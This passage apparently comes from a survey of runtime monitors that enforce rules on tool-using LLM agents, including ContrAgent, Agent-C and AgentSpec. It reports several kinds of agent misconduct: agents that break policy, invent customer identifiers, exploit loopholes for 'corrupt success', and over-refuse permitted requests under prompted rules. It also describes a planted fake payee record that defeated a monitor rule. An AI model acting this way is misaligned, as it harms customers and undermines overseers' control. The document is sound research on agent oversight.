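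Documentation was good evidence for a tool's preconditions but poor evidence for its effects. For example, the documentation for a calendar search might describe the result as a list of events, while the next tool needs the identifier of one event. A contract that omits the identifier fails to connect the two tools. Traces supply the missing effects, because comparing the known facts before and after a successful call shows what the call added. In a test on 283 steps, contracts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation led to the right next tool 84.1% of the time, and adding traces raised this to 100%.

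To use the contracts, Babu and Iyer relied on a filter from their earlier paper, *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026). The filter starts from the known facts, searches for a shortest sequence of tools that produces the goal, and shows the agent only the first tool in it. For the goal `refunded`, with B17 still active, the agent would see only `cancel`. They compared five ways of choosing what to show on 102 tasks with 100 synthetic tools, averaging over four models:

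| What the agent sees | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 0.775 | 26,172 |
| Five tools that match the request's keywords | 0.620 | 4,482 |
| Every tool whose preconditions hold | 0.620 | 4,648 |
| The next tool, by hand-written contracts | 0.990 | 2,532 |
| The next tool, by learned contracts | 0.980 | 2,528 |

The learned contracts did almost as well as the hand-written ones. The difference was about four runs out of 408, all with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

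The third row bears most directly on preconditions. Agents succeeded less often when every tool whose preconditions failed was hidden than when all tools were visible. The earlier paper found the same, with agents completing 65% of tasks when those tools were hidden and 83% when all were visible. A plausible explanation is that agents looked for substitutes. An agent that wants to refund B17 but can't see `refund` may use `issue_voucher` instead of first getting the approval that `refund` requires. Babu and Iyer observe that a tool can be usable without being useful, but this doesn't explain the difference, because it is just as true when all tools are visible.

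The search accounts for much of the high scores in the last two rows. When only one tool is visible, the model only has to fill in the arguments. Those hardly affected the scores here, because the simulated tools gave a fixed answer for each combination of task and tool. Going by Babu and Iyer's description, an agent that named the wrong calendar event would still have succeeded. They also gave the filter each task's goal in symbols, whereas the airline's customers state theirs in ordinary language.

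Whoever wrote the fixed vocabulary had already done some of the learning by deciding that an event identifier was worth tracking and naming it. If the airline's vocabulary has no term for a disputed payment, no contract can mention disputes, however much evidence there is. The contracts also lack PDDL's `not`, so a refund can't delete `payment_held`, and nothing in the contract prevents a second refund.

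The traces were mostly successful ones, taken from the benchmark's own correct solutions. The 283 steps also came from the correct solutions, which makes the perfect score on them less impressive. Successful calls are also weak evidence about preconditions. If every logged refund was for a card payment, we can't tell from the log whether `refund` requires a card or whether nobody happened to pay another way. A failed call would help to settle this, but we still couldn't learn the airline's policy from logged failures, because any unapproved refunds that the payment system accepts would be logged as successes.

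A contract can be too strict or too loose. If it wrongly requires a card payment, the agent never sees `refund` when a customer has paid by bank transfer, and that customer doesn't get the money. Documentation-based contracts left agents with no visible tool in 7.8% of steps. If the contract omits the approval, the agent sees `refund` too early and may pay someone who isn't entitled to it. Customers will complain about a missing refund, but few will report one they shouldn't have received. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review learned contracts for high-risk tools.

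### Hand-written rules for a household robot

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) plans household tasks for a simulated robot, using conditions written by hand in about 250 lines of Python. Its symbolic state has five fields: where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. To pick something up, the robot must have found an object and be holding nothing. To put something into a container, it must first have opened the container.

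Before the robot moves, a checker goes through the whole plan. It tests the first action's precondition, updates the five fields with the action's effects, then does the same for the next action. If the plan has the robot pick up a potato before opening the fridge, the checker stops there and gives the reason, and the language model rewrites that part of the plan. Checking a plan takes about 0.008 milliseconds and doesn't use the language model.

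Bui and colleagues also put the checker in front of other planners. Across four models and 38 tasks, it blocked 206 actions. They measured the benefit by the share of steps that the simulator accepted, which is a good measure because the simulator does not depend on the 250 lines. For a planner that writes its whole plan in one go, the share rose by 10.7 percentage points. For three planners that plan more carefully, including SAGE itself, the gains were between 1.6 and 8.1 points, and none was statistically significant.

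About 96% of the full SAGE system's steps satisfied the rules, but only 71% were accepted, against 60% for the one-go planner. The gap between 96% and 71% arises because the checker treats every action as having its listed effect. After "find the potato", the potato counts as found even if the kitchen has none. Bui and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to object names, since the models often name objects that are absent or that have a different name in the simulator. This is the grounding problem again, and more rules of this kind would not solve it.

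In the ablations, removing the checker meant SAGE could no longer guarantee valid plans, removing the repair step left it unable to recover from failures, and removing its memory of example plans made it do worse on a cold start. VirtualHome, a separate benchmark, isolates the checker's effect better because it has its own model of what actions do. On 305 tasks there, the checker removed redundant steps and made plans from the two smallest models more executable by nearly four points, but it made plans from a larger model slightly less executable. The share of correct plans did not change.

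Bui and colleagues also had a program try actions in the simulator and infer the rules from which ones worked. It recovered 14 of the 16 hand-written rules. Unlike Contract2Tool's traces, these trials included failures, which show when a condition is necessary. The method suits a simulated kitchen, where a failed action does no harm. An airline could try the same on a test copy of its payment system, but it would again learn only what the system accepts.

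### Valid calls and finished tasks

The gap between SAGE's rules and its simulator suggests checking the real environment instead of a remembered one. StateMirror, which Shan and colleagues built after their study of failed calls, does this for coding agents. When an agent proposes to run a script, StateMirror works out which files and modules the script needs and looks for them on disk. On 2,508 human-labelled actions, 94% of the calls it flagged were invalid, and it found 72% of all invalid calls. It typically took 1.5 milliseconds. Three language models judged the same actions from a description of the repository, and the best of them did much worse and took about 18 seconds.

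StateMirror misses conditions that depend on values not visible in the call, such as a file name that the script computes while running. When it can't determine whether a condition holds, it lets the call through. That is reasonable for a script that can crash without doing harm, but a refund check that did the same would repeat the fail-open mistake of STORM and Gemini CLI.

Shan and colleagues then took 79 tasks in which StateMirror had detected an invalid call and let the agent continue from that point, once with blocking and once without. Blocking reduced the time by 15.8% and the tokens by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 of the tasks either way. Without the check, it read the error message and tried something else.

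Preconditions can do more for reliability than this result and the unchanged correctness of SAGE's plans might suggest. In these environments, an invalid call usually fails by itself, so the check only saves the agent a wasted step. But a payment system may accept an unapproved refund, and the check then prevents a loss that the agent can't undo by trying again. Measures of finished tasks don't capture this benefit, and an agent may even score better without the check, because it finishes sooner if it pays without approval.

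For the airline, then, the useful precondition reads the approval for the named booking from the booking database at the moment of the call. It would stop an invented booking number, a refund before approval and a second refund of the same booking. It would not stop the agent from refunding the wrong booking if that booking also qualified for a refund, or from refunding one that a supervisor had approved by mistake.

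A precondition can also depend on past actions only if the state records them. Suppose the agent may pay up to 50 euros in compensation without approval, and it makes four payments of 50 euros to the same customer. Each call satisfies `amount <= 50`. A precondition could limit the total if the database kept a running sum. Otherwise the check has to cover the whole trace.

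## Can rules about the order of actions be enforced while an agent runs?

A monitor that stops the second of four 50-euro compensation payments has to keep a record of the first. The monitor for "no refund before approval" also keeps a record, but only of whether an approval has happened. A programmer could write that monitor by hand, but an airline with dozens of rules about order, amounts and repetition needs a notation for the rules and a program that turns each rule into a monitor.

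### From a rule to an automaton

One such notation is linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf. Its formulas combine simple facts about a single step, such as "this call is a refund", using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). Four other operators connect different steps of a run.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p holds at the next step | X confirm: the next call sends a confirmation |
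| F p ("eventually") | p holds now or at some later step | F confirm: a confirmation goes out before the run ends |
| G p ("always") | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬refund: the agent never issues a refund |
| p U q ("until") | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | (¬refund) U approve: an approval comes, and no refund comes before it |

In this notation, "no refund before approval" is

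((¬refund) U approve) ∨ G ¬refund

The part after the ∨ covers sessions with no refund. Without it, the agent would break the rule in a session where the customer only asked about baggage, because "until" requires the approval to happen at some point.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use LTLf in ContrAgent, a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools. Their example of a refund policy also sets a limit of 42 dollars:

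G (refund → amount ≤ 42)

A program can translate such formulas into a deterministic finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and exactly one next state for each combination of facts. Each state stands for what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. For "until", the translation relies on the equation

p U q = q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U q))

In words, "p until q" holds now if q holds now, or if p holds now and "p until q" holds from the next step. If the agent begins by cancelling B17, there has been no approval and no refund, so the same formula carries over to the next step. If an approval comes, the order rule is satisfied for good. If a refund comes first, the formula becomes false and nothing later can repair it. The order rule and the limit together give three states:

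| Current state | After an approval | After a refund of at most 42 | After a larger refund | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved | Approved | Broken | Broken | Unapproved |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Broken | Approved |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Now suppose a supervisor approves a refund for B17 and the agent tries to pay 50 dollars.

| Step | Proposed call | State it would lead to | Monitor's response |
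|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `cancel(B17)` | Unapproved | pass |
| 2 | `approve(B17)` | Approved | pass |
| 3 | `refund(B17, 50)` | Broken | block |
| 4 | `refund(B17, 42)` | Approved | pass |

ContrAgent evaluates each call before the tool receives it, so the 50 dollars never leave the account. It also removes the rejected call from its trace, so the automaton stays in the "approved" state and the agent can still make the smaller refund. The comparison of 50 with 42 happens outside the automaton, which receives only "true" or "false". This comparison is the grounding step, and here ordinary code can do it by reading the call's name and arguments.

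ContrAgent keeps the remaining formula and rewrites it after every step instead of building the whole automaton in advance, so a check takes no longer at step 500 than at step 5. It reports a breach when the formula simplifies to "false". Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen later than the step that made compliance impossible, for example if two remaining requirements contradict each other but the rewriting doesn't reveal the contradiction.

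Like the simpler monitor, these formulas don't distinguish between bookings or limit the number of refunds. ContrAgent has other tests for such cases, including one that compares an argument with a recorded value and one that counts calls. A limit of one call to the compensation tool would block the second of the four payments. A limit on the total amount would need a new test, because ContrAgent's list of tests doesn't include a running sum of payments.

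### Obligations and the end of a session

A monitor can prevent the 50-dollar refund by withholding one call, but it has no similar way to make an agent do something. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. An automaton can block every action except serving that customer, but the seller can still stop working.

ContrAgent can apply much the same restriction to an agent. Under the rule G (refund → X confirm), the agent must send a confirmation immediately after each refund. After a refund, ContrAgent requests the confirmation and rejects any other call, but the agent can still end the conversation without sending it. The looser rule G (refund → F confirm) lets the agent do other things before confirming. This rule is an obligation, so the monitor can't flag a missing confirmation as a violation during the run.

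The end of the session changes this, since nothing can follow a finished trace. When the agent wants to stop, ContrAgent lists the open obligations and asks the agent to meet them. If the agent stops anyway, the verdict changes from inconclusive to "fail". The check still can't produce the confirmation.

A monitor that can make calls could send the missing confirmation itself if it had the customer's address and the amount, but it couldn't make a supervisor approve a refund or a bank complete a transfer. The end of a session is also the wrong deadline for some obligations. If the bank takes three days to pay, an end-of-session check on "every approved refund is eventually paid" will report a failure when nothing has gone wrong.

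A monitor may be unable to enforce even a safety property if it doesn't control the step that breaks it. For example, the passage of time can break the rule "paid within five days", and Schneider points out that nobody can stop time. Enforcement also requires that the monitor observes every relevant step and that the agent cannot alter the monitor. For the airline, the fact `refund` therefore has to cover every way of returning money. If the agent can also use `bank_transfer` or run its own code against the payment system, a monitor that watches only the refund tool enforces very little.

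### Three ways to check the same rule

AgentSpec and Agent-C also check an agent's calls before the calls take effect. They differ from ContrAgent mainly in where they keep the history of the run.

| | AgentSpec | Agent-C | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a rule | Trigger, predicates, response | Formula about calls at different times | LTLf assumption and guarantee |
| History of the run | Inside the predicates' code | In the formula | In the formula and in counters |
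| Question at each call | Are the predicates true? | Can any continuation still satisfy the rules? | Has the remaining formula become false? |
| Response to a breach | Stop, ask a person, run a set action, or have the model reconsider | Make the model generate another call | Block, redirect, or pass to a person |

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for rules. A refund rule in it might be:

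```
rule @refund_needs_approval
trigger refund
check !approved_earlier
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent proposes a refund, AgentSpec runs `approved_earlier`, a Python function that can read the customer's request and the trace. If the function finds no approval, AgentSpec asks a person whether to go ahead. A rule can also trigger when the agent finishes, to check the session at its end. The rule's response can be a call that AgentSpec makes itself.

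AgentSpec has no operators such as "before" or "until", so whoever writes `approved_earlier` has to code the order check by hand. The function can test anything Python can, but another program can't easily determine from the code whether two rules conflict, or whether a run can still end up following the rules.

Agent-C, from Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, states the order explicitly:

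```
Before(refund(booking = b1), True,
       approve(booking = b2), b1 == b2)
```

Agent-C translates this into first-order logic, which can make statements about all bookings and all times:

for all t and b: if `refund(b)` happens at t, then `approve(b)` happens at some t′ < t

It then uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula about numbers, text and other data can be made true. Suppose the supervisor approves B17 at step 2 and the agent proposes a refund of B18 at step 3. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and uses the solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy the rule. The rule requires an approval of B18 at step 1 or 2. Neither step contains one and later steps can't change that, so the solver finds no valid continuation and Agent-C rejects the call.

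Agent-C also has an `After` rule for obligations such as sending a confirmation after a refund. The solver allows the refund because the agent can still send the confirmation later. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker that rules out further calls and runs the solver again. If an obligation is still unmet, the run ends with an error status.

Rules in Agent-C can also look up current data through read-only functions. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, although its prompt forbade this. With Agent-C checking the payment method on record, the agent refused and passed the customer to a human. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data during the check, the same assumption Meyer had to make about concurrent programs.

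If Agent-C rejects a call, the model has to generate another. With open-weight models, whose internal probabilities are accessible, Agent-C can restart generation from the beginning of the call. With commercial models, it has to send the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace can be continued in a way that satisfies the rules, it still can be after any call that Agent-C allows. The proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will find such a continuation.

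ContrAgent's rules have two parts because an agent may break a rule through no fault of its own. The assumption A describes what the agent's environment must provide, and the guarantee G describes what the agent must then do. A run satisfies the contract if A → G is true. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, A is that a policy service provides valid authorisation data, and G is that the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service supplies a false limit and the agent pays too much, the report attributes the failure to the service.

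Meyer's contracts likewise release the supplier from its obligations when a precondition fails, but ContrAgent blocks a call that permanently breaks either part of the contract. It can also withhold a tool's reply if the reply breaks an assumption, though this doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

The verdict on who is to blame can change during a recorded run. If the agent overpays at step 3 and the policy service breaks assumption A at step 5, the agent gets no blame in the final verdict, because A was false of the run as a whole. An airline that uses such verdicts to compare agents would also have to look at the order of the failures.

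Before any agent runs, ContrAgent also checks whether its contracts can all be satisfied together. This would catch a conflict between a rule that requires an approval in every session and a rule that forbids approvals. But if one rule requires a confirmation immediately after a refund and another requires a log entry immediately after a refund, the check finds no conflict, because a run without refunds satisfies both. The agent still can't follow both rules after it issues a refund.

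### Results with AgentSpec and Agent-C

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs code, a simulated household robot and a self-driving system. The coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run 422 programs. Hand-written rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, which is about right if one excludes two categories where the agent's programs turned out not to contain the intended flaw. Without them, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

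With the rules in place, the robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, and its completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the predicates took one to three milliseconds. But the published examples mostly concern a single action, such as pouring water onto something that mustn't get wet, so they are weak evidence about rules for the order of actions.

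Kamath and colleagues tested such rules on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a written policy. They added 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as the details of someone else's order. They measured conformance, the share of runs that break none of the formal rules, and safe success, the share of tasks completed correctly without breaking any (they call this "utility"). These are their headline figures, in per cent:

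| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Safe success without Agent-C | Safe success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4 | 100 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 100 | 66.1 | 70.6 |

The conformance figures combine ordinary and adversarial tasks. Without Agent-C, Sonnet followed the rules in 93% of the ordinary retail tasks and 70% of the ordinary airline tasks, but in only 12 of the 34 adversarial tasks. The safe success rates for ordinary tasks in the detailed results are lower than the headline figures. With Agent-C, they rise by around three points for both models, from about 66% to 69% for Sonnet and from about 61% to 64% for GPT-5.

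On the airline tasks, Sonnet's conformance rose by 30 points, but its safe success rose by only 1.5. So most of the runs that Agent-C kept within the rules still didn't complete the task. Since Agent-C enforces the same formal rules that define conformance, 100% conformance doesn't show whether those rules match the written policy.

AgentSpec can be compared with Agent-C on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. Kamath and colleagues also included DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the written policy. The figures are percentages for ordinary tasks:

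| Method | Retail conformance | Retail safe success | Airline conformance | Airline safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |

Agent-C had a large lead in retail, but AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks within the rules. AgentSpec failed to enforce some restrictions on cancelling flights, and Kamath and colleagues argue that its rules can't refer to data held by the tools. However, AgentSpec's predicates are Python functions, which could in principle query a booking database. The gap may depend partly on how Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules. They also used only one kind of response to violations, rejecting the call.

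Agent-C made the ordinary tasks slower. With Qwen3-32B, a task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 409 with AgentSpec and 333 without a guard. Part of the extra time is spent generating replacement calls, and some may come from longer conversations, since an agent that skips authentication finishes sooner.

### More rules at once

Putting the rules in the agent's prompt is much easier than formalising them, so a monitor is worth building only if it works better than a prompt. Xiao and colleagues compared the two on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven domains, including a bank, a hotel and a library. They ran 40 tasks per domain with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured success as the percentage of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety as the percentage of forbidden tasks that it did not complete.

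| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91 | 32 | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64 | 94 | 0.905 s |
| Second model as judge | 24 | 98 | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the judge made the agent safe largely by stopping it from doing permitted things too. With ContrAgent, the agent was as safe as with the judge and almost as successful as it was without rules. ContrAgent added about 135 milliseconds, or 7%, to the typical task, which took 1.96 seconds without any guard. Checking a single call takes a median of about 0.1 milliseconds, even with 38 to 65 contracts loaded, so most of the added time must come from elsewhere, perhaps from extra turns the model takes after ContrAgent blocks a call.

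The difference grows with the number of constraints in a procedure. Each cell below gives success and then safety, in per cent:

| Method | 1–2 constraints | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 93 / 79 | 82 / 44 | 84 / 29 | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 |
| Rules in the prompt | 87 / 100 | 62 / 98 | 73 / 83 | 48 / 90 | 18 / 84 |
| Second model as judge | 68 / 100 | 26 / 98 | 12 / 100 | 12 / 100 | 6 / 96 |
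| ContrAgent | 78 / 100 | 77 / 100 | 86 / 100 | 83 / 92 | 100 / 100 |

With one or two constraints, an agent with the rules in its prompt was as safe as ContrAgent and succeeded more often. With ten or more, the prompted agent refused most permitted requests and still completed some forbidden ones. ContrAgent evaluates each contract separately, so a long procedure doesn't make any one rule harder to check.

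The prompt's safety also depends on the model. With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success rate still fell, from 90% to 68%.

The ContrAgent experiment is good evidence that a monitor can enforce many precise rules without preventing the agent from doing its work. However, Xiao and colleagues compiled their contracts from the structured graphs of constraints that SOPBench supplies. An airline whose policy exists only as a document would first have to produce rules of that quality.

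### Time limits and recorded runs

LTLf counts steps, but many policies count hours. Metric first-order temporal logic can express time limits and, like Agent-C's rules, can refer to every booking or payee. "Refund a booking only if someone approved it in the last 24 hours" becomes

G for all b: refund(b) → ONCE[0,24] approve(b)

where ONCE[0,24] means "at some point in the last 24 hours". A monitor can enforce this rule, although it can't enforce "paid within five days". An approval expires as time passes, but the agent breaks the rule only by making a refund, and the monitor can block that call.

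*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this logic on recorded runs from three collections, without running any agents. AgentDojo contains attacks that hide instructions in emails and other tool results, STAC contains chains of innocent-looking calls that end in harm, and R-Judge contains safe and unsafe agent records. The researchers checked the STAC traces with MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic, and used their own program with the same rules for the other two collections.

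Each of the five general rules requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. The AgentDojo runs below used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Recorded runs | Number of runs | Share in which a rule fired |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
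| AgentDojo, ordinary runs | 123 | 29.3% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 270 | 16.3% |

A monitor that interrupts 29% of ordinary runs would be a nuisance in live use, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend the general rules only for selecting runs that a person should review. The false alarms occur because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, not because of the logic. The user sends one message and cannot approve anything afterwards, so a rule that payments need approval fires on every payment, as a check against a simple list of risky tools would.

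This is a flaw of the attack collections, not of agent records in general. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed any data. Kekatos and colleagues couldn't measure attack detection on these runs because τ-bench doesn't label attacks.

A rule that used more of the history raised fewer false alarms but detected fewer attacks. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, replacing "payments need approval" with "pay only someone who already appears in the account records" cut the share of ordinary runs with a false alarm from 44% to 24%. The share of successful attacks detected also fell, from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm figures come from only 25 GPT-4o runs, but false alarms also fell clearly in a larger set of runs from many models.

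This rule also has a weakness, because an attacker can write to the trace. Kekatos and colleagues added a line of text that looked like an account record and named the attacker as a known payee. The rule then failed to fire in 94% of the runs where it had fired before. They changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the account service could still defeat the revised rule.

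Mistakes in grounding also affected the results. The program recognised approvals by keywords in tool names, and the keyword "ack", meant for "acknowledge", also matched Slack tools. After the researchers corrected this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. On STAC, MonPoly agreed exactly with two other monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. This is strong evidence that all three evaluated the formulas correctly, but they would all have accepted a tool call wrongly identified as an approval.

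None of the three collections records the time of each call, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test time limits. In one of these logs, MonPoly accepted an export of data 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. This confirms that the logic can express such a rule, but it doesn't measure how often agents would break it.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. A live monitor might have blocked the harm in these cases. But nobody interrupted the agents in these recordings, so they don't show what an agent would have tried after being blocked.

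## What happens to the task after an action is blocked?

If the agent proposes `refund(B17)` without an approval and the monitor blocks the call, the agent might ask a supervisor, tell the customer that no refund is due, try another tool, propose the same call again or give up. Ray argues in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) that blocking can change what an agent proposes next, so researchers have to run the agent with the monitor in place to find out what it does.

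### Safe and unsafe success

τ-bench scores a run by comparing the final database with the correct one, and ignores how the agent got there. An agent that refunds an eligible customer without checking the customer's identity gets full marks. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, therefore divide successes into safe and unsafe ones. For each run, let R be 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise, and let V be 1 if the agent broke at least one rule and 0 otherwise. Over n runs:

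success = (1/n) Σ R

safe success = (1/n) Σ R(1 − V)

unsafe success = success − safe success

A monitor can move these numbers in opposite directions, as in this invented example of 100 refund requests:

| Outcome | Without a monitor | With a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 40 | 52 |
| Unsafe success | 30 | 0 |
| Failure | 30 | 48 |
| All successes | 70 | 52 |

The monitor blocks a call in each of the 30 runs that would otherwise have been unsafe successes. The agent finds a permitted way to finish 12 of these runs and fails the other 18, so the ordinary benchmark score falls by 18 points and safe success rises by 12.

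Sometimes the correct outcome is no refund. In one of Sah and colleagues' runs, a customer with a basic economy ticket claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a full refund. The record showed that the booking was more than 24 hours old, so the policy didn't allow a refund, and the checker blocked the agent's attempt to issue one. The agent explained the policy, kept to the recorded date when the customer insisted, and transferred the customer to a human. The benchmark counted this as a success.

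Unsafe success can be very common. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke a procedural rule in 48 of 58 runs that had a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such results "corrupt success". In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that received full credit on a task that required cancelling two bookings, although it never checked whether the customer had already flown any of the flights. It also upgraded one booking to business class before cancelling it, apparently because the policy lets business passengers cancel.

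Some violations leave the database in the wrong final state, as when an agent cancels a booking it should have left alone. The run would fail anyway, so blocking the call can only help. Other violations still lead to the right final state, and blocking one of these can turn a success into a failure. Studies of blocking disagree partly because they contain different proportions of these two types of violation.

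### The verifier-tax study

Sah and colleagues ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They tried each task three times with each model under three designs, which makes 2,970 runs:

- **Tool-Calling:** the model calls the tools directly and nothing checks the calls.
- **Triad:** the same model also acts as a planner and as a verifier, which reviews each action before it takes effect.
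- **Triad-Safety:** the verifier's prompt also contains the policy rules.

When the verifier rejects an action, the model gets the reason and can revise its proposal. After three rejections in one turn, the system accepts the last proposal by default.

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. After an intervention, the agent succeeded in about 21% of runs at best and almost never at worst. The two designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the baseline, and the "verifier tax" in the paper's title refers to this extra computation.

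Most of the violations involved invented identifiers. An agent must identify the customer before it changes an order, normally by looking up details the customer provides, but the models often made up those details. In one run, the customer hesitated to share personal information, so the agent searched for a placeholder name and postcode. According to Sah and colleagues, the search gave it access to an account and the run counted as a success. An audit found invented or unsupported data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs.

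Dantas and colleagues take the study as evidence that enforcement reduces safe success, on the grounds that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes. They rate the certainty of this claim as very low because nobody has replicated the study. But the study's own baseline doesn't support the claim either. The figures are percentages of runs:

| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Success, Triad-Safety | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, Triad | Safe success, Triad-Safety |
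|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier. Adding one left it there or raised it slightly, and total success hardly changed. In this study, then, the verifier greatly increased token use but did not clearly reduce the number of completed tasks.

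The two models together failed about four tasks in five, whether or not the verifier intervened. Runs with no rejection and no tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time, and runs with only a rejection succeeded 18.7% of the time. With Triad-Safety, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded after 20.9% of policy rejections in the airline tasks and 17.4% in retail, not far below its overall success rates of 23.3% and 21.5%. The recovery rate of zero is for a separate category, safety rejections in retail, and for GPT-OSS-20B it is based on only three cases.

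The 94% interception rate for GPT-OSS-20B in retail is hard to reconcile with the audit. More than 600 of that model's 690 retail runs with a verifier must have contained a violation that got through. If those violations were only 6% of the non-compliant proposals, the verifier would have had to reject more than 9,000 others, but the verifiers rejected only about 2,500 in the whole study. The interception rate must therefore leave out most of the invented identifiers. One likely reason is that the verifier's prompt required it to approve every tool that searches for data, since an agent needs such tools to identify the customer, so it would have approved a search for an invented customer.

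Accepting the last proposal after three rejections happened in only 28 runs, though it sounds like a worse flaw. When Sah and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the total number of successes fell by one.

The verifier was a small language model instructed to approve the kind of call in which many violations began, so these results don't test a symbolic monitor. The study does show that these two models rarely complete the tasks within the rules. A perfect monitor would therefore have turned most of their unsafe successes into failures, unless it also helped them find a permitted route. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing the prompted check with a "strict grounding gate", a program that allows a call only if every identifier in it already appears in the session. This is an ordinary trace check, and it would stop an agent from searching for a customer nobody had mentioned.

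### Blocking with ordinary code

In later experiments, deterministic checks raised task success in some settings and slightly lowered it in others. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put four short Python checks in front of the tools in τ²-bench's airline tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, ordinary success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a second experiment with three times as many runs. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test.

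The checks raised success because the airline tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the policy forbids it. 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures left the database wrong without producing any error, whereas a blocked agent learns that something is wrong while the booking is still intact. On the 26 tasks where a check blocked something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. Even with the checks, two thirds of the runs on the 26 tasks failed, because blocking a wrong action often wasn't enough to get the agent to take the right one.

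Almost all the improvement came from one check, which tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation and was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another of the four checks was right only 5% of the time. The checks added little in the retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden changes.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) examines what to tell the agent after a block. The researchers wrote the monitor's rules in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom tasks. Average success was 72.7% without the monitor. It fell to 68.9% when the agent learned only that its call had not run, and to 70.9% when the reply also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. The hints raised the number of recovered actions from 34 to 48. They helped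 four of the models, but the largest did worse with hints (71.2%) than without them (75.9%). The monitor could do little to improve results here, because the unguarded agents had made only a few dozen forbidden changes.

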